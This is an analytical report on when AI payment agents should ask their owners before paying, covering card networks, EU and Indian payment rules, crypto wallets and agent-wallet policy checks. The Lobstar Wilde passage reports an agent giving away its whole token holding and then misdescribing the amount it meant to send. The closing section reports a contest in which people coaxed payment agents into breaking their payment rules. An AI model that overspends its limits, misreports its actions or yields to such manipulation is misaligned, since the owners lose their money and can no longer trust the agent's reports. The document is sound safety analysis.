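| What went wrong | How the money comes back | r | D | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
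| Card payment, chair never arrives | Chargeback | 0.95 | $20 | 11.1% |
| Card payment, wrong chair | Return, less $30 restocking fee and $20 shipping | 0.75 | $60 | 3.7% |
| Card payment, wrong nonrefundable ticket | It doesn't | 0 | $200 | 1.1% |
| Wire to the wrong supplier | Supplier may cooperate | 0.5 | $110 | 2.0% |

The agent doesn't know which of these mistakes it might be making, so it has to average over them. With a 4% chance of refusal, it should ask about the chair once r falls below about 0.77. The restocking fee and shipping together lower r that far only if at least about nine in ten of the purchases the owner would refuse are wrong choices rather than missing deliveries. The nonrefundable ticket has the same threshold as the $200 crypto transfer, even though the agent paid for it by card.

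An agent can read a return policy before it pays, which makes this one of the easier inputs to improve. Goodwin recommends that payment platforms analyze merchants' terms and warn users about unfavorable ones. It also describes an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the user set, but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never said that the connection had to allow enough time for this. The user could bring a claim against the agent's provider, but the outcome would depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records survive. The time such a claim takes belongs in h, the recovery effort, and for a $200 ticket the value of that time could easily exceed the refund.

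### What the networks require of agents

In July 2026, Visa (2026) announced that agents were making live purchases from independent European merchants. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to April 18 of that year. FBT Gibbons found express provisions on agents in Visa's public rulebook that month, but none in Mastercard's public transaction rules. Mastercard was setting its requirements through separate programs for agent payments.

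Visa and Mastercard both control which agents can pay. Visa's published conditions for developers require a platform to get approval and join a registry, which Visa uses to check the signatures of the platform's agents. The agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes tokens tied to one agent and separate identifiers for agent purchases, so that banks can apply different risk rules to those purchases. Mastercard also requires agents to register under its Agent Pay Acceptance Framework.

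The networks also want proof of what the user asked for. Visa says the agent's request for payment credentials must match the instructions the user authenticated, and the merchant's request must match the agent's. Mastercard's version, Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, is a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents it as an audit trail for settling disputes. The article is a product announcement by Mastercard's chief digital officer, so it isn't evidence about how such disputes turn out.

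Comparisons like these can stop an agent from spending $300 when its limit is $200, but not from choosing badly within the limit. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* describes an agent that is allowed to spend "under $500 at travel merchants" and books the wrong flight. The account was valid, the agent stayed within its limit and the merchant did its job. TinyFish found no dispute code for agent purchases in either network's public guides.

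It also quotes a Visa rule that makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". But Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, claims Visa has confirmed that its zero-liability guarantee covers agent transactions. The two are hard to reconcile unless the guarantee excludes mistakes by an agent the cardholder chose to use. The payment processor Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes how merchant, issuer and platform divide losses as largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond straightforward fraud. On this evidence, a designer has no good reason to raise r just because an agent uses an approved token.

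### A promise to cover the agent's mistakes

In April, American Express announced plans to go further and offer purchase protection for errors by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* gives preliminary terms for the benefit, which would apply to US cards. American Express must have received the purchase instructions that the cardholder authenticated, and the purchase must have departed from them. The cardholder would first have to try to return the item, where possible. The protection would then cover the full amount and other reasonable charges caused by the mistake. Musat explains that if somebody had compromised the agent, American Express would treat the payment as fraud, not as an agent error.

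The wording of the instruction would therefore affect how much the owner can recover. Under the terms, claims may fail if the instruction is subjective, with words such as "best" or "really nice". A request for the best deal on running shoes might get no protection, while a request for a returnable black chair under $200 would be easier to verify.

If the protection works as described and the owner gets back everything except $10 worth of time, D is $10 and the threshold for the chair rises to 22%. But this assumes that asking leaves the protection intact, and it may not. If the agent shows the owner the wrong chair and the owner approves it without looking closely, the purchase matches what the owner authenticated, and American Express could reasonably reject the claim. The owner would then have to return the chair, and D would be $60 again.

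With those figures, acting costs $10 × p on average. Asking costs $2 + 0.1 × $60 × p, since the owner misses one mistake in ten. Asking is cheaper only when p is above 50%. This is odd because asking is meant to protect the owner, but it also creates evidence against them. Verifiable Intent could have a similar effect, since it records that a consumer was present and approved the cart. A platform could avoid much of the problem by keeping the original instruction on record and treating a later approval as a check against it, but the dispute rules would have to distinguish between the instruction and the approval.

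### The issuer's own threshold

A card issuer makes a similar choice for every payment, between approving it and stopping to check. Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues (2013), in *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection Using Bayes Minimum Risk*, gave the issuer a rule that depends on the amount. Missing a fraud costs the whole amount of the payment. Flagging a payment costs a fixed sum for handling it, whether or not it turns out to be fraudulent. So the issuer should intervene when

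probability of fraud × amount > handling cost.

If handling costs $2, the issuer should check a $200 payment once the probability of fraud exceeds 1%, and a $2,000 payment once it exceeds 0.1%. This is the escalation rule with r set to 0 and a check that always works. Elkan's bank example also counted the profit on good transactions and the cost of annoying a customer.

Bahnsen and colleagues tested the rule on real transactions from a large European card processor. Measured in money, it improved on standard fraud-detection methods by up to 23%. The rule multiplies a probability by an amount, so it needs accurate probabilities, but many classifiers only rank payments from more to less suspicious. Their follow-up, *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with Calibrated Probabilities* (2014), therefore corrected the probabilities before applying the rule, which reduced losses further.

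The issuer's check doesn't replace the agent's, though, because the issuer checks for fraud and the agent checks whether the owner would refuse the purchase. If the firm's real agent buys the wrong chair from a real shop for a normal amount, the purchase is unlikely to be fraudulent, but the owner might still be quite likely to refuse it.

### When European payers must confirm again

European law settles part of this choice with fixed rules. Payers generally have to confirm electronic payments through strong customer authentication, which combines two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For a remote payment, the confirmation is tied to the amount and payee, so the payer approves that specific payment. FBT Gibbons points out that an agent can't receive a text-message code or supply a fingerprint. Unless the payer has already authenticated the instructions in some other way,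 the bank in effect escalates for the agent by asking the payer to confirm.

Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lists the payments that can skip this step. Its low-value exemption covers remote payments of up to €30. The provider must track either the total since the last authentication, with a limit of €100, or the number of payments, with a limit of five. These limits would interrupt an agent that splits one transfer into ten small ones, but only after some of them had gone through.

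Another exemption covers trusted beneficiaries. The payer authenticates once to add a payee to a list held by the bank, and later payments to that payee can skip authentication whatever the amount, though the bank may still require it. A list of counterparties that the principal has approved in advance is called an *allowlist*. It confirms that the payee is the right one, but a particular invoice can still be wrong. If 1% of payments to a trusted supplier were duplicates or had the wrong amount, and the money couldn't be recovered, the expected loss on a $2,000 payment would be $20, so the agent should still ask.

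The exemption for transaction risk analysis comes closest to a cost-weighted threshold. A provider with a low enough fraud rate can skip authentication for larger remote payments, up to a ceiling that rises as the rate falls. Multiplying each maximum fraud rate by its ceiling gives the expected fraud loss that the rule allows on a payment of that size.

| Ceiling | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Tolerated loss, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers | Tolerated loss, credit transfers |
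|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 | 0.015% | €0.015 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 | 0.01% | €0.025 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 | 0.005% | €0.025 |

If the handling cost were constant, as in Bahnsen and colleagues' rule, the tolerated loss would be the same in every row for cards. The maximum fraud rate would then fall from 0.13% at €100 to 0.052% at €250 and 0.026% at €500. The actual limit is close to this at €250 but more than twice as strict at €500. Above €500, the exemption isn't available, however low the provider's fraud rate.

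These tolerated losses are far smaller than the $2 that a question costs the design firm's owner. At €60 an hour, 15 cents pays for nine seconds, which is about enough time to touch a fingerprint sensor but not to look up a contractor's invoice. So the European figures would be a poor default for an agent whose questions take some thought to answer.

They also don't measure the risk of any single payment. The fraud rate is the value of the provider's fraudulent remote payments of that type over 90 days, divided by the value of all its remote payments of that type in the same period, including those the payer authenticated. The provider must separately check each payment for warning signs such as unusual spending, malware or a high-risk payee location. If its fraud rate stays above the limit for two quarters in a row, it loses the exemption for payments of that size.

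The regulation counts fraud whether or not anybody gets the money back. The stricter limits for credit transfers could reflect the difficulty of reversing them or a lower rate of fraud on transfers to begin with.

The ceilings and rates may change under the EU's new Payment Services Regulation, on which Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The Commission's 2023 proposal left the exemptions to technical standards that the European Banking Authority would draft, and kept the 2018 figures in use until those standards replace them. The proposal's refund rules could matter more to agents. Payers would get the same refund rights for merchant-initiated payments under a standing mandate as they have for direct debits, which they can reverse within eight weeks without giving a reason. If an agent's purchases counted as such payments, r would be close to 1 for eight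 weeks even when the agent had made the mistake. They may not count, because FBT Gibbons finds that agent purchases fit neither of the card networks' existing categories, cardholder-initiated and merchant-initiated payments.

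## India's proposed one-hour hold on transfers

Bank transfers usually have no equivalent of a chargeback, so the best time to stop a mistaken one is before the money leaves the payer's bank. In April 2026, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), proposed a one-hour hold on many transfers above ₹10,000 (about $108) to give payers more time to do this. The proposal appeared in a discussion paper, *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds*.

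The proposal targeted authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks or pressures someone into sending money. The RBI calls these payments "authorised" because the payer approved them, although the payer would have refused if they had known the truth. An agent that pays a fake invoice is in much the same position.

Under the proposal, the payer's bank would debit the account provisionally and wait an hour before sending the money. The payer could cancel during that hour for any reason. If the payment looked unusual, the bank could also explain its suspicion and ask the payer to confirm, but it would send the money if the payer did. The RBI argued that fraudsters rely on urgency and constant pressure, and that a delay would give victims a chance to think.

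### Amount, recourse and known payees

The bank would hold a transfer only if it was above the ₹10,000 limit, went to somebody other than a merchant, and went to a payee who wasn't on the payer's allowlist. These conditions roughly match the three inputs to the escalation threshold. The limit tests the amount. The merchant exemption tests recoverability, because banks and payment firms vet merchants and the payment networks typically offer chargebacks, while the RBI found no comparable safeguard for transfers between accounts. The allowlist tests whether the payer already trusts the payee.

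Unlike p × D, the rule doesn't let one factor make up for another. A ₹9,000 transfer to a stranger would go through immediately, and so would a ₹1 million transfer to a listed supplier whose invoice had an extra zero. The limit also applies to each transaction separately, with no running total like Europe's, so splitting a large transfer into small ones would avoid the hold.

News reports disagree about the third condition. The RBI's proposal would hold a transfer to any payee the payer hasn't listed, even a landlord the payer has paid every month for years, though automatic recurring payments are exempt. Outlook Business' *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay for Transactions Above ₹10,000 to Fight Digital Fraud* (2026) describes a delay on transfers "to new payees", and Moneylife's *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026) also limits it to new beneficiaries. This part of the RBI's text mentions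 new payees only where it describes the rules in Singapore and Sweden.

A payer could also list a complete stranger and send the money at once, because the RBI didn't propose a waiting period before a payer could list a new payee. Or the payer could exempt a single urgent transfer without listing anyone. The RBI acknowledged that fraudsters might persuade victims to do this. It also proposed that a trusted person approve large transfers by vulnerable customers, and suggested a 24-hour wait before the customer could change that person. A similar wait before an allowlist entry took effect would have closed much of this gap.

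### Why ₹10,000?

The RBI supports the limit with data from India's national cybercrime reporting portal. Transfers above ₹10,000 made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but about 98.5% of the money lost. The portal recorded 2.8 million digital payment frauds in 2025, worth ₹229 billion. If the same percentages applied that year, the average fraud was about ₹179,000 above the limit and about ₹2,200 below it.

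These figures show that the hold could exclude more than half of fraud cases and still cover nearly all the losses. They don't show how likely a transfer above the limit is to be fraudulent, because that also depends on how many legitimate transfers exceed the limit. Large payments also make up most of the value of legitimate transfers, so their high share of fraud losses doesn't by itself mean they are unusually risky.

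A rough calculation shows how much the missing number matters. Business Standard's *Bankers see merit in RBI's one-hour e-payment lag despite cost concerns* quotes a senior banker who says UPI, India's main instant payment system, handles around 26 billion payments a month. Many of those are small or go to merchants. The table uses the 2025 fraud totals to show what would follow if the hold applied to different shares of that traffic.

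| Share of UPI payments held | Payments held per year | Fraudulent share | Fraud loss per held payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 312 million | 1 in 250 | ₹724 |
| 1% | 3.1 billion | 1 in 2,500 | ₹72 |
| 5% | 15.6 billion | 1 in 12,400 | ₹14 |

The table leaves out unreported fraud and may include some frauds that the hold wouldn't cover. In the middle row, if the hold prevented a fifth of the losses, it would save about ₹14.50, or 16 cents, per payment. It would be worth having only if the combined cost per payment of an hour's delay and of running the system were less than that.

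### The banks' case for ₹25,000

Banks mostly accepted the delay but wanted it to apply only to larger transfers. In NDTV Profit's *Bankers Oppose RBI's 1-Hour Lag On Online Transfers Over Rs 10,000*, bankers said the threshold should be at least ₹25,000, because ₹10,000 was too low for better-off customers and could slow UPI's growth. One also wanted exemptions for tax payments and emergencies. Others told Business Standard that even a small fraction of UPI traffic would be an enormous number of payments to hold, which would require new architecture and much more storage. The Telegraph's *Speed-safety tightrope* notes that banks can't charge merchants for processing UPI payments, so they would find it hard to recover these costs.

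The proposal would exempt purchases from shops, so it wouldn't affect the case a banker raised with The Telegraph, that nobody buying a phone for more than ₹10,000 would want to wait an hour. An industry source raised a better objection in Business Standard's *Banks okay with RBI's payment delay proposal, seek easing of ₹10,000 cap*, that fraudsters might switch to merchant payments because of the exemption.

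The RBI's figures give the request some support. Its discussion paper reports that transfers above ₹50,000 account for nearly 92% of the value of reported fraud. Transfers between ₹10,000 and ₹50,000 therefore account for only about 6.5%, and a limit of ₹25,000 would miss only part of that. If half of all transfers above ₹10,000 were below ₹25,000, holding one of these would save at most about 13% as much as the average hold, or less than ₹2 in the example above. The actual proportion might be very different, but the banks could count it.

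Compensation also weakens the case for holding smaller transfers. Mint's *Digital fraud* (2026) reports that under separate RBI rules, individuals and sole proprietors who lose up to ₹50,000 to fraud can recover 85% of the net loss or ₹25,000, whichever is less. Someone who lost ₹25,000 would get back all but ₹3,750, while someone who lost ₹60,000 would get nothing. But each person can claim only once in a lifetime, and the scheme mostly shifts the loss to the RBI and the banks, which fund it. The scheme covers fraud, so it probably wouldn't help an owner whose agent paid the wrong supplier by mistake.

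A banker who supported the delay told Business Standard there was "no scientific method" for choosing the limit and that the only way was to try one and see. A trial would help, but the choice isn't arbitrary. For each range of amounts, the RBI would need to know the number of legitimate transfers, the losses from fraud, the share of those losses that a hold prevents, and the harm done by an hour's delay. The first two could come from existing records.

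### What the RBI did next

T. Rabi Sankar, a former RBI deputy governor, described the hold as an "idea" on which the bank wanted feedback. Comments closed on May 8, and the RBI published draft rules on November 23. *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments* (Panda, 2026) reports that the draft leaves out the one-hour hold. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026), citing other reports, says the RBI dropped it. But on December 1, Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026) still listed delayed credit among the safeguards the RBI was exploring, so the hold may return.

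The RBI is taking comments on the draft until December 14. If it adopts the rules, they would take effect by July 1, 2027, according to Mint's *RBI proposes new rules to protect bank accounts from fraud* (2026).

Customers would get more control in place of the hold. They could limit the size of each payment, the total sent to one payee in a day, and the total sent through each payment channel. This answers the complaint that a single limit is too low for some customers, but customers would have to work out the right limits themselves. They could also use a "stop switch" to block new outgoing payments. The switch wouldn't affect recurring payments they had already set up, so an agent that paid through one could continue.

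The trusted person remains in the draft, but as an option for all individual customers. Customers would choose an amount above which the trusted person had to approve a transfer. The trusted person would see the amount and the payee, and the bank would reject the transfer unless they approved it within an hour. This check wouldn't apply to UPI payments, which one banker estimated at nearly 90% of online transactions.

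A trusted person can help because the fraudster probably hasn't been manipulating them. Asking the victim to confirm again may achieve little, because the victim still believes the fraudster's story. Similarly, the owner of the design firm may spot a fake invoice that has fooled the agent, if the agent shows the owner the invoice itself and not just its own summary.

### A hold compared with a question

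A hold requires less of the owner than a question, because a held payment goes through if the owner does nothing, while a question stops the payment until the owner answers. But a hold delays every legitimate payment and stops only the mistakes that the owner notices in time.

An agent can hold a transfer without a bank's help by scheduling it for an hour later and sending the owner a notice with a cancel button. Let w be the cost of the hold itself, including the delay and a glance at the notice, and let s be the chance that the owner cancels an unauthorized payment in time. The average total cost of holding is then w + p(1 − s)D, compared with pD for acting and c + p(1 − q)D for asking.

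For the $200 wire to a supplier, D was $110. As before, a question costs $2 and the owner catches 90% of unauthorized payments when asked. Suppose a hold costs 25 cents and the owner cancels half of the unauthorized payments in time.

| Refusal probability p | Act | Hold | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | **$0.22** | $0.36 | $2.02 |
| 2% | $2.20 | **$1.35** | $2.22 |
| 8% | $8.80 | $4.65 | **$2.88** |

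On these numbers, the agent should send the money immediately if p is below about 0.45%, hold it if p is between 0.45% and 4.0%, and ask if p is higher. Without the option of a hold, it would start asking at 2.0%. For a $2,000 wire with the same odds of recovery, D is $1,010 and holding is best only if p is between about 0.05% and 0.43%. Even with a hold available, the agent should therefore ask about large transfers at fairly low levels of doubt.

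The result depends on the owner seeing the notice. If the owner canceled only one unauthorized payment in ten, a hold would never be the cheapest choice for the $200 wire. For payments that can't wait, such as a tax payment due within the hour, w could be much more than 25 cents.

### How long to wait, and for which payments

The RBI chose an hour because the first hour after a fraudulent payment is critical for stopping the money from moving on. An hour may be long enough for a victim to calm down or call a relative. It is less likely to help with a fake invoice, because the real contractor might not complain about the missing payment for weeks. As with the project folder and the client's decision, waiting is useful only if relevant information could arrive in time.

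According to the RBI, 2024 regulations let British banks hold an outgoing transfer for up to 72 hours, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty. The bank must tell the payer why, and it can use the time to contact the payee's bank or the police. Holding one transfer in 72 for the full period would cause the same total delay as holding every transfer for an hour. The British approach would work better for a bank that could reliably identify suspicious transfers, while the Indian hold would give some protection even when the bank suspected nothing. The RBI asked whether its own delay should depend on the bank's view of the risk.

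In Singapore, according to the RBI, certain risky steps trigger a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours, during which the bank may suspend or limit outgoing payments. These steps include setting up digital banking on a new device, resetting important credentials and starting a first transfer to a new payee. Under this rule, unlike the Indian proposal, newness alone is a reason to wait. Swedish banks also announced cooling-off periods and extra confirmation for new payees in 2024, with each bank deciding the details.

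Some banks offer the delay as an option. Payment Expert (2026) reports that several British app-based banks, including Monzo, let users cancel a payment after sending it. Customers who choose a delay presumably mind it less than those who have no choice, which makes w smaller. But the people most at risk of fraud may not choose it.

The RBI doesn't report how much fraud any of these foreign delays prevented. A count of canceled payments alone wouldn't show this, because some people would cancel legitimate payments and some victims would try again after the fraudster called back.

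### How risky is a first payment?

The RBI's fraud figures also don't separate first-time payees from others. Even if nearly all fraud went to new payees, the agent couldn't estimate p without also knowing what share of legitimate transfers goes to new payees.

Suppose that one transfer in 2,500 is fraudulent, and that first-time payees receive 90% of fraudulent transfers but only 10% of all transfers. The fraud rate is then 0.36% for new payees and about 0.004% for known ones. A first payment is 81 times as likely to be fraudulent as a later one, but more than 99% of first payments are still legitimate.

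With these proportions, the hold described in news reports would be better than the one the RBI proposed, because a hold on new payees alone would cover 90% of the fraud cases while delaying only 10% of transfers. Payers could get a similar result under the RBI's version, but they would have to list everyone they already pay. A small first payment could defeat a rule about new payees, however, just as it could mislead an agent that counts approvals.

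The 0.36% covers only fraud, so it can't replace the design firm's 4%, which covers every reason the owner might refuse. If fraud were the only risk, the agent should send a $200 wire to a new supplier immediately and hold a $2,000 one for an hour.

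## Crypto transfers and payee rules in agent wallets

A one-hour hold works because the money is still at the payer's bank. When the design firm's agent sends $200 in cryptocurrency to a contractor's address, no bank holds the money, and nobody can cancel the transfer once the network has confirmed it. The worked example therefore uses a recovery fraction r of zero, which is about right for a stranger's address but too low for some other payees.

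### Why a confirmed transfer has no chargeback

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. To make a payment, the agent's wallet uses a secret key to sign a message that gives the amount and the recipient's address. The computers check that the signature is valid and that the sender has enough money, but they can't check whether the owner wanted the payment. They then add the payment to the ledger. Later entries build on it, so removing it would mean getting most of the network to rewrite the ledger.

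No institution can take money back from an ordinary crypto address, so the sender recovers it only if the recipient signs a new transfer. Confirmation also takes time. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, that an agent may retry a payment when it sees a delayed or inconsistent status. The owner then pays twice if both attempts go through.

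The owner can arrange some protection in advance through escrow, in which a third party or a program on the blockchain holds the money until the seller delivers. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol for agent wallets in which the buyer's and seller's agents both sign the same record of the item, price, delivery deadline and arbitrator. An escrow program can check both signatures, but AESP relies on other software for the escrow itself. Without escrow or something like it, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a confirmed payment proves that the money moved but not that the seller delivered. Like a chargeback, escrow helps little when the seller delivers exactly what the agent mistakenly ordered.

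Tether and Circle, which issue the two main dollar-backed tokens, can freeze their tokens at a particular address after a transfer, usually at the request of the police or a court. A freeze stops the recipient from spending the tokens but doesn't by itself return them, and it comes too late if the recipient has already exchanged them for something else. Bitcoin and SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, have no issuer with this power.

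Otherwise the owner has to rely on the recipient's goodwill, which helps when the recipient is a business that wants more work. Suppose the agent pays a regular contractor's $200 invoice twice, four in five such contractors would return the money, and asking for it takes $10 worth of the owner's time. The unrecovered loss D is then $50, and with the usual $2 cost per question and 90% catch rate, the threshold for asking is 4.4%. For a stranger who returns nothing, the threshold is 1.1%.

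### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026, an agent trying to send a stranger about $310 worth of a token sent its entire holding of that token instead. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent, Lobstar Wilde, as an experiment. He gave it a wallet containing $50,000, an X account and permission to spend the money however it chose. He explained what went wrong in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under his online name, pashpashpash. HODL FM, a crypto news site, reproduces his February 23 post announcing the explanation.

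According to Pash, strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave its wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. When people begged for money on X, the agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, sending it to them and posting a mocking comment.

Then a bug made the session unusable, and Pash had to start a new one, which wiped the agent's working memory. The software normally saves important facts to disk before it shortens a long conversation, but a crash doesn't trigger that step. Pash had the agent read its old conversations to catch up, and it recovered the tipping habit but not the fact that the wallet already held 52 million tokens.

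A stranger then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of the token and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook its whole balance for the amount it had just bought and sent all of it.

Crypto media give a slightly different account. *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026) reports that the agent intended to send 52,439 tokens but sent 52,439,283, a thousand times as many, and includes an X user's suggestion that it misread the token's decimal places. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives nearly the same numbers. Pash's explanation mentions neither the smaller number nor a decimal error. It is also very unlikely that a $310 tip would equal exactly one thousandth of the wallet's balance, so someone may have calculated the smaller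 number from the larger one. At the market price most reports used, $310 would have bought about 37,000 tokens, which makes the transfer about 1,400 times too large.

### What were the tokens worth?

Estimates of the loss differ by a factor of eleven. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in an intergovernmental database of AI incidents, gives $441,000. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* also gives $441,000, Pash says roughly $450,000, and ForkLog and Finance Magnates say about $250,000.

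These figures multiply the number of tokens by a market price set by recent, mostly small trades, and anyone who sells 5% of a new token's supply at once will push that price down. SolanaFloor says blockchain records show the recipient selling within about fifteen minutes, reportedly for around $40,000. Chloe and Finance Magnates repeat the $40,000, but Pash's explanation doesn't mention the sale, so the figure comes only from crypto media.

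With the worked example's $2 question and 90% catch rate, and nothing recovered, the thresholds are:

| Value used for D | Threshold p* | Act only if the chance of refusal is below |
|---|---|---|
| $310, the intended tip | 0.72% | 1 in 140 |
| $40,000, the recipient's reported proceeds | 0.0056% | 1 in 18,000 |
| $250,000, the lower market value | 0.00089% | 1 in 112,500 |
| $441,000, the higher market value | 0.00050% | 1 in 198,000 |

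The agent should have asked Pash first, whichever valuation is used. Pash would almost certainly have refused to give away the whole holding, and even at the $40,000 valuation, a 1-in-18,000 chance of refusal would have justified asking.

The $40,000 figure for Pash's loss is closer to the cash he could have raised that afternoon, since he would have been selling into the same thin market. He might have made much more by selling slowly, or nothing if the token had collapsed first. An agent that can't tell which value is right should use the higher one, because overestimating D leads at worst to an unnecessary question, which costs $2.

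Pash also reports that publicity about the mistake brought in so many trading fees that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. This shouldn't count as recovery, because the agent had no reason to expect the fees and few mistaken transfers get that much publicity.

### Check the transaction, not the agent's description

If Lobstar Wilde had applied the threshold before sending the tip, it would have used $310 as the amount. Pash found the tipping amusing and had told the agent to have fun, so the chance that he would refuse another $310 tip could easily have been below 0.72%. The agent would have been right to send $310 without asking, but it would still have sent 52 million tokens.

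Asking first might not have helped either. If the agent had asked Pash whether it could send a beggar $310 in tokens, he would probably have said yes. The agent's later account of the mistake was also unreliable. According to ForkLog, it posted that it had meant to send $4, but the stranger had asked for 4 SOL.

So both the calculation and any question to the owner have to use the amount in the transaction the wallet is about to sign. Ordinary software can decode the transaction and read the recipient, token and amount. Decoding would have caught this mistake whether it came from a lost memory or a misplaced decimal point.

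Lobstar Wilde's habit of tipping strangers caused a separate problem, because it made a new recipient look routine. For the design firm, an unfamiliar address is unusual, so a new payee raises the chance of refusal. A rule that made the agent ask about every new payee would have interrupted Pash at each tip, and he would probably have turned the rule off.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) recommends that agents escalate when the counterparty is new or the amount is unusual. For an agent that tips strangers, every counterparty is new, so only the test on the amount is useful. The earlier tips showed that Pash tolerated small gifts to strangers, but they were no evidence that Pash would tolerate gifts a thousand times larger.

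Lobstar Wilde was giving money to beggars for its own amusement. Pash describes the story about the uncle as made up, but a true story would have led to the same transfer. This counts against Chloe's view that the loss was partly due to social engineering, meaning manipulation through a believable story. Gong's suggestion is more relevant. He or she proposes reviewing suspiciously confident actions in ambiguous situations, as well as actions the agent is unsure about, and Lobstar Wilde gave no sign of doubt about how many tokens it had bought.

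### AESP's eight checks

Wang's protocol puts a check of this kind between the agent and the key. A separate program holds the key and decodes each transaction before signing it. It takes the recipient, token and amount from the transaction itself, not from what the agent says about it, and refers anything it can't decode to the owner. The owner sets one or more policies, and for each policy the program runs eight checks in order:

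1. *Amount.* The payment is within the limit for a single transaction.
2. *Time.* The payment falls within the permitted hours.
3. *Address.* The recipient is on the allowlist, if the policy has one.
4. *Chain.* The payment uses an approved blockchain.
5. *Method.* The operation is of an approved kind.
6. *First payment.* If the owner has turned this check on, the agent has already made a successful payment under this policy.
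7. *Balance.* The payment leaves at least a minimum amount in the wallet.
8. *Budget.* The payment keeps total spending within daily, weekly and monthly limits.

Each check is a *fixed gate*, a rule that requires asking the owner whenever one stated condition holds, regardless of other factors. If a payment passes all eight checks under any one policy, the program signs it. Otherwise the owner gets a request that expires after 30 minutes by default. Because passing under one policy is enough, a single loosely written policy can override several strict ones.

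The sixth check tests only whether the agent has paid anybody under the policy, not whether the payee is new. If the design firm's agent makes its first payment to a printer the owner has used for years, the owner reviews that payment. The sixth check will then pass the next payment even if it goes to a stranger.

After the first payment, only the address allowlist catches new payees, and it is optional. If the owner leaves it empty, none of the eight checks on later payments depends on who receives the money. That may be why Wang requires a fingerprint or face scan to clear the list, but only an ordinary confirmation to add an address. An owner could also write a separate policy for each payee, listing only that payee's address. The sixth check would then work as a test for new payees, but the owner would have more policies to maintain.

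An allowlist protects the owner only if the addresses on it are correct. Zhang and colleagues describe how counterfeit listings and lookalike domains can lead an agent to the wrong payee. If the owner approves an address from a fake listing, the allowlist will allow later payments to the thief. The owner should therefore confirm a new address through another channel, such as a phone call to the contractor.

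AESP would probably have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer. It sets a separate limit for each token, and a payment in a token without a limit fails. Strangers created the LOBSTAR token after Pash had set up the wallet, so every LOBSTAR tip would have gone to him for approval until he chose a limit. If he had then set one with a few hundred dollars in mind, the transfer would have failed the first check by a wide margin. A minimum balance or a daily budget would also have stopped it. The allowlist would have caught it too, but it would also have caught every tip he was happy with. The sixth check would have passed it because the agent had tipped people before. A restart wouldn't have changed this, because AESP stores its limits and payment records where the agent can't alter them.

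The dollar value of a limit set in tokens changes with the token's price. SolanaFloor reports that the tokens Lobstar Wilde gave away were soon worth almost $550,000 on paper, about 25% more than at the time of the transfer. A limit set in dollars would avoid this problem, but the wallet would need a reliable source of prices.

All of this depends on the agent having no other way to use the key. Wang states this assumption and says the policy guarantee is void if an agent can call the signing functions directly. The owner can also freeze the agent. The program then stops signing for it, but transactions it has already signed can still go through.

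### Targets that nobody has tested

Wang hypothesizes that AESP will automatically block at least 90% of unauthorized transactions while blocking or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones, and that it will add less than 200 milliseconds to a typical transaction. The paper describes how to test both hypotheses but reports no results.

The planned security test may also be too easy. About 950 of its 1,000 simulated attacks break at least one condition that the program checks, and all 500 legitimate requests satisfy every condition, so a program that applied its own rules correctly would meet both parts of the target almost automatically. The test would measure whether the software works as written, but not how often the rules catch payments that an owner would refuse. The other 50 or so attacks come closer to measuring this, because each payment passes every check and only the pattern of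 payments is suspicious.

It's also unclear what "automatically block" means here. In the full protocol, when a payment fails a check, the owner is asked whether it should go through. Wang says that these escalations shouldn't count as security successes and acknowledges the risk of approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests start approving them without reading. But a version that silently dropped every payment that failed a check could score well on blocking and still be annoying to use.

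### What attackers did to a payment agent

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a contest with $6,500 in prizes in which people tried to talk a payment agent at a simulated bank into breaking its payment rules. Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of their attempts against 14 language models. Each model ran once with direct access to the payment tool and once behind a program that checked every transfer against the rules and blocked those that broke them.

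The contest had five levels, each with its own rules. The last column shows how often the models requested a payment when they had direct access.

| Level | Rules | Runs with a payment request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any payee | 11% |
| 2 | Three approved payees | 3% |
| 3 | One approved payee, with spending limits | 0.1% |
| 4 | One approved payee, with spending limits and audit codes | 79% |
| 5 | No payments, although the prompt tells the model to try | 25% |

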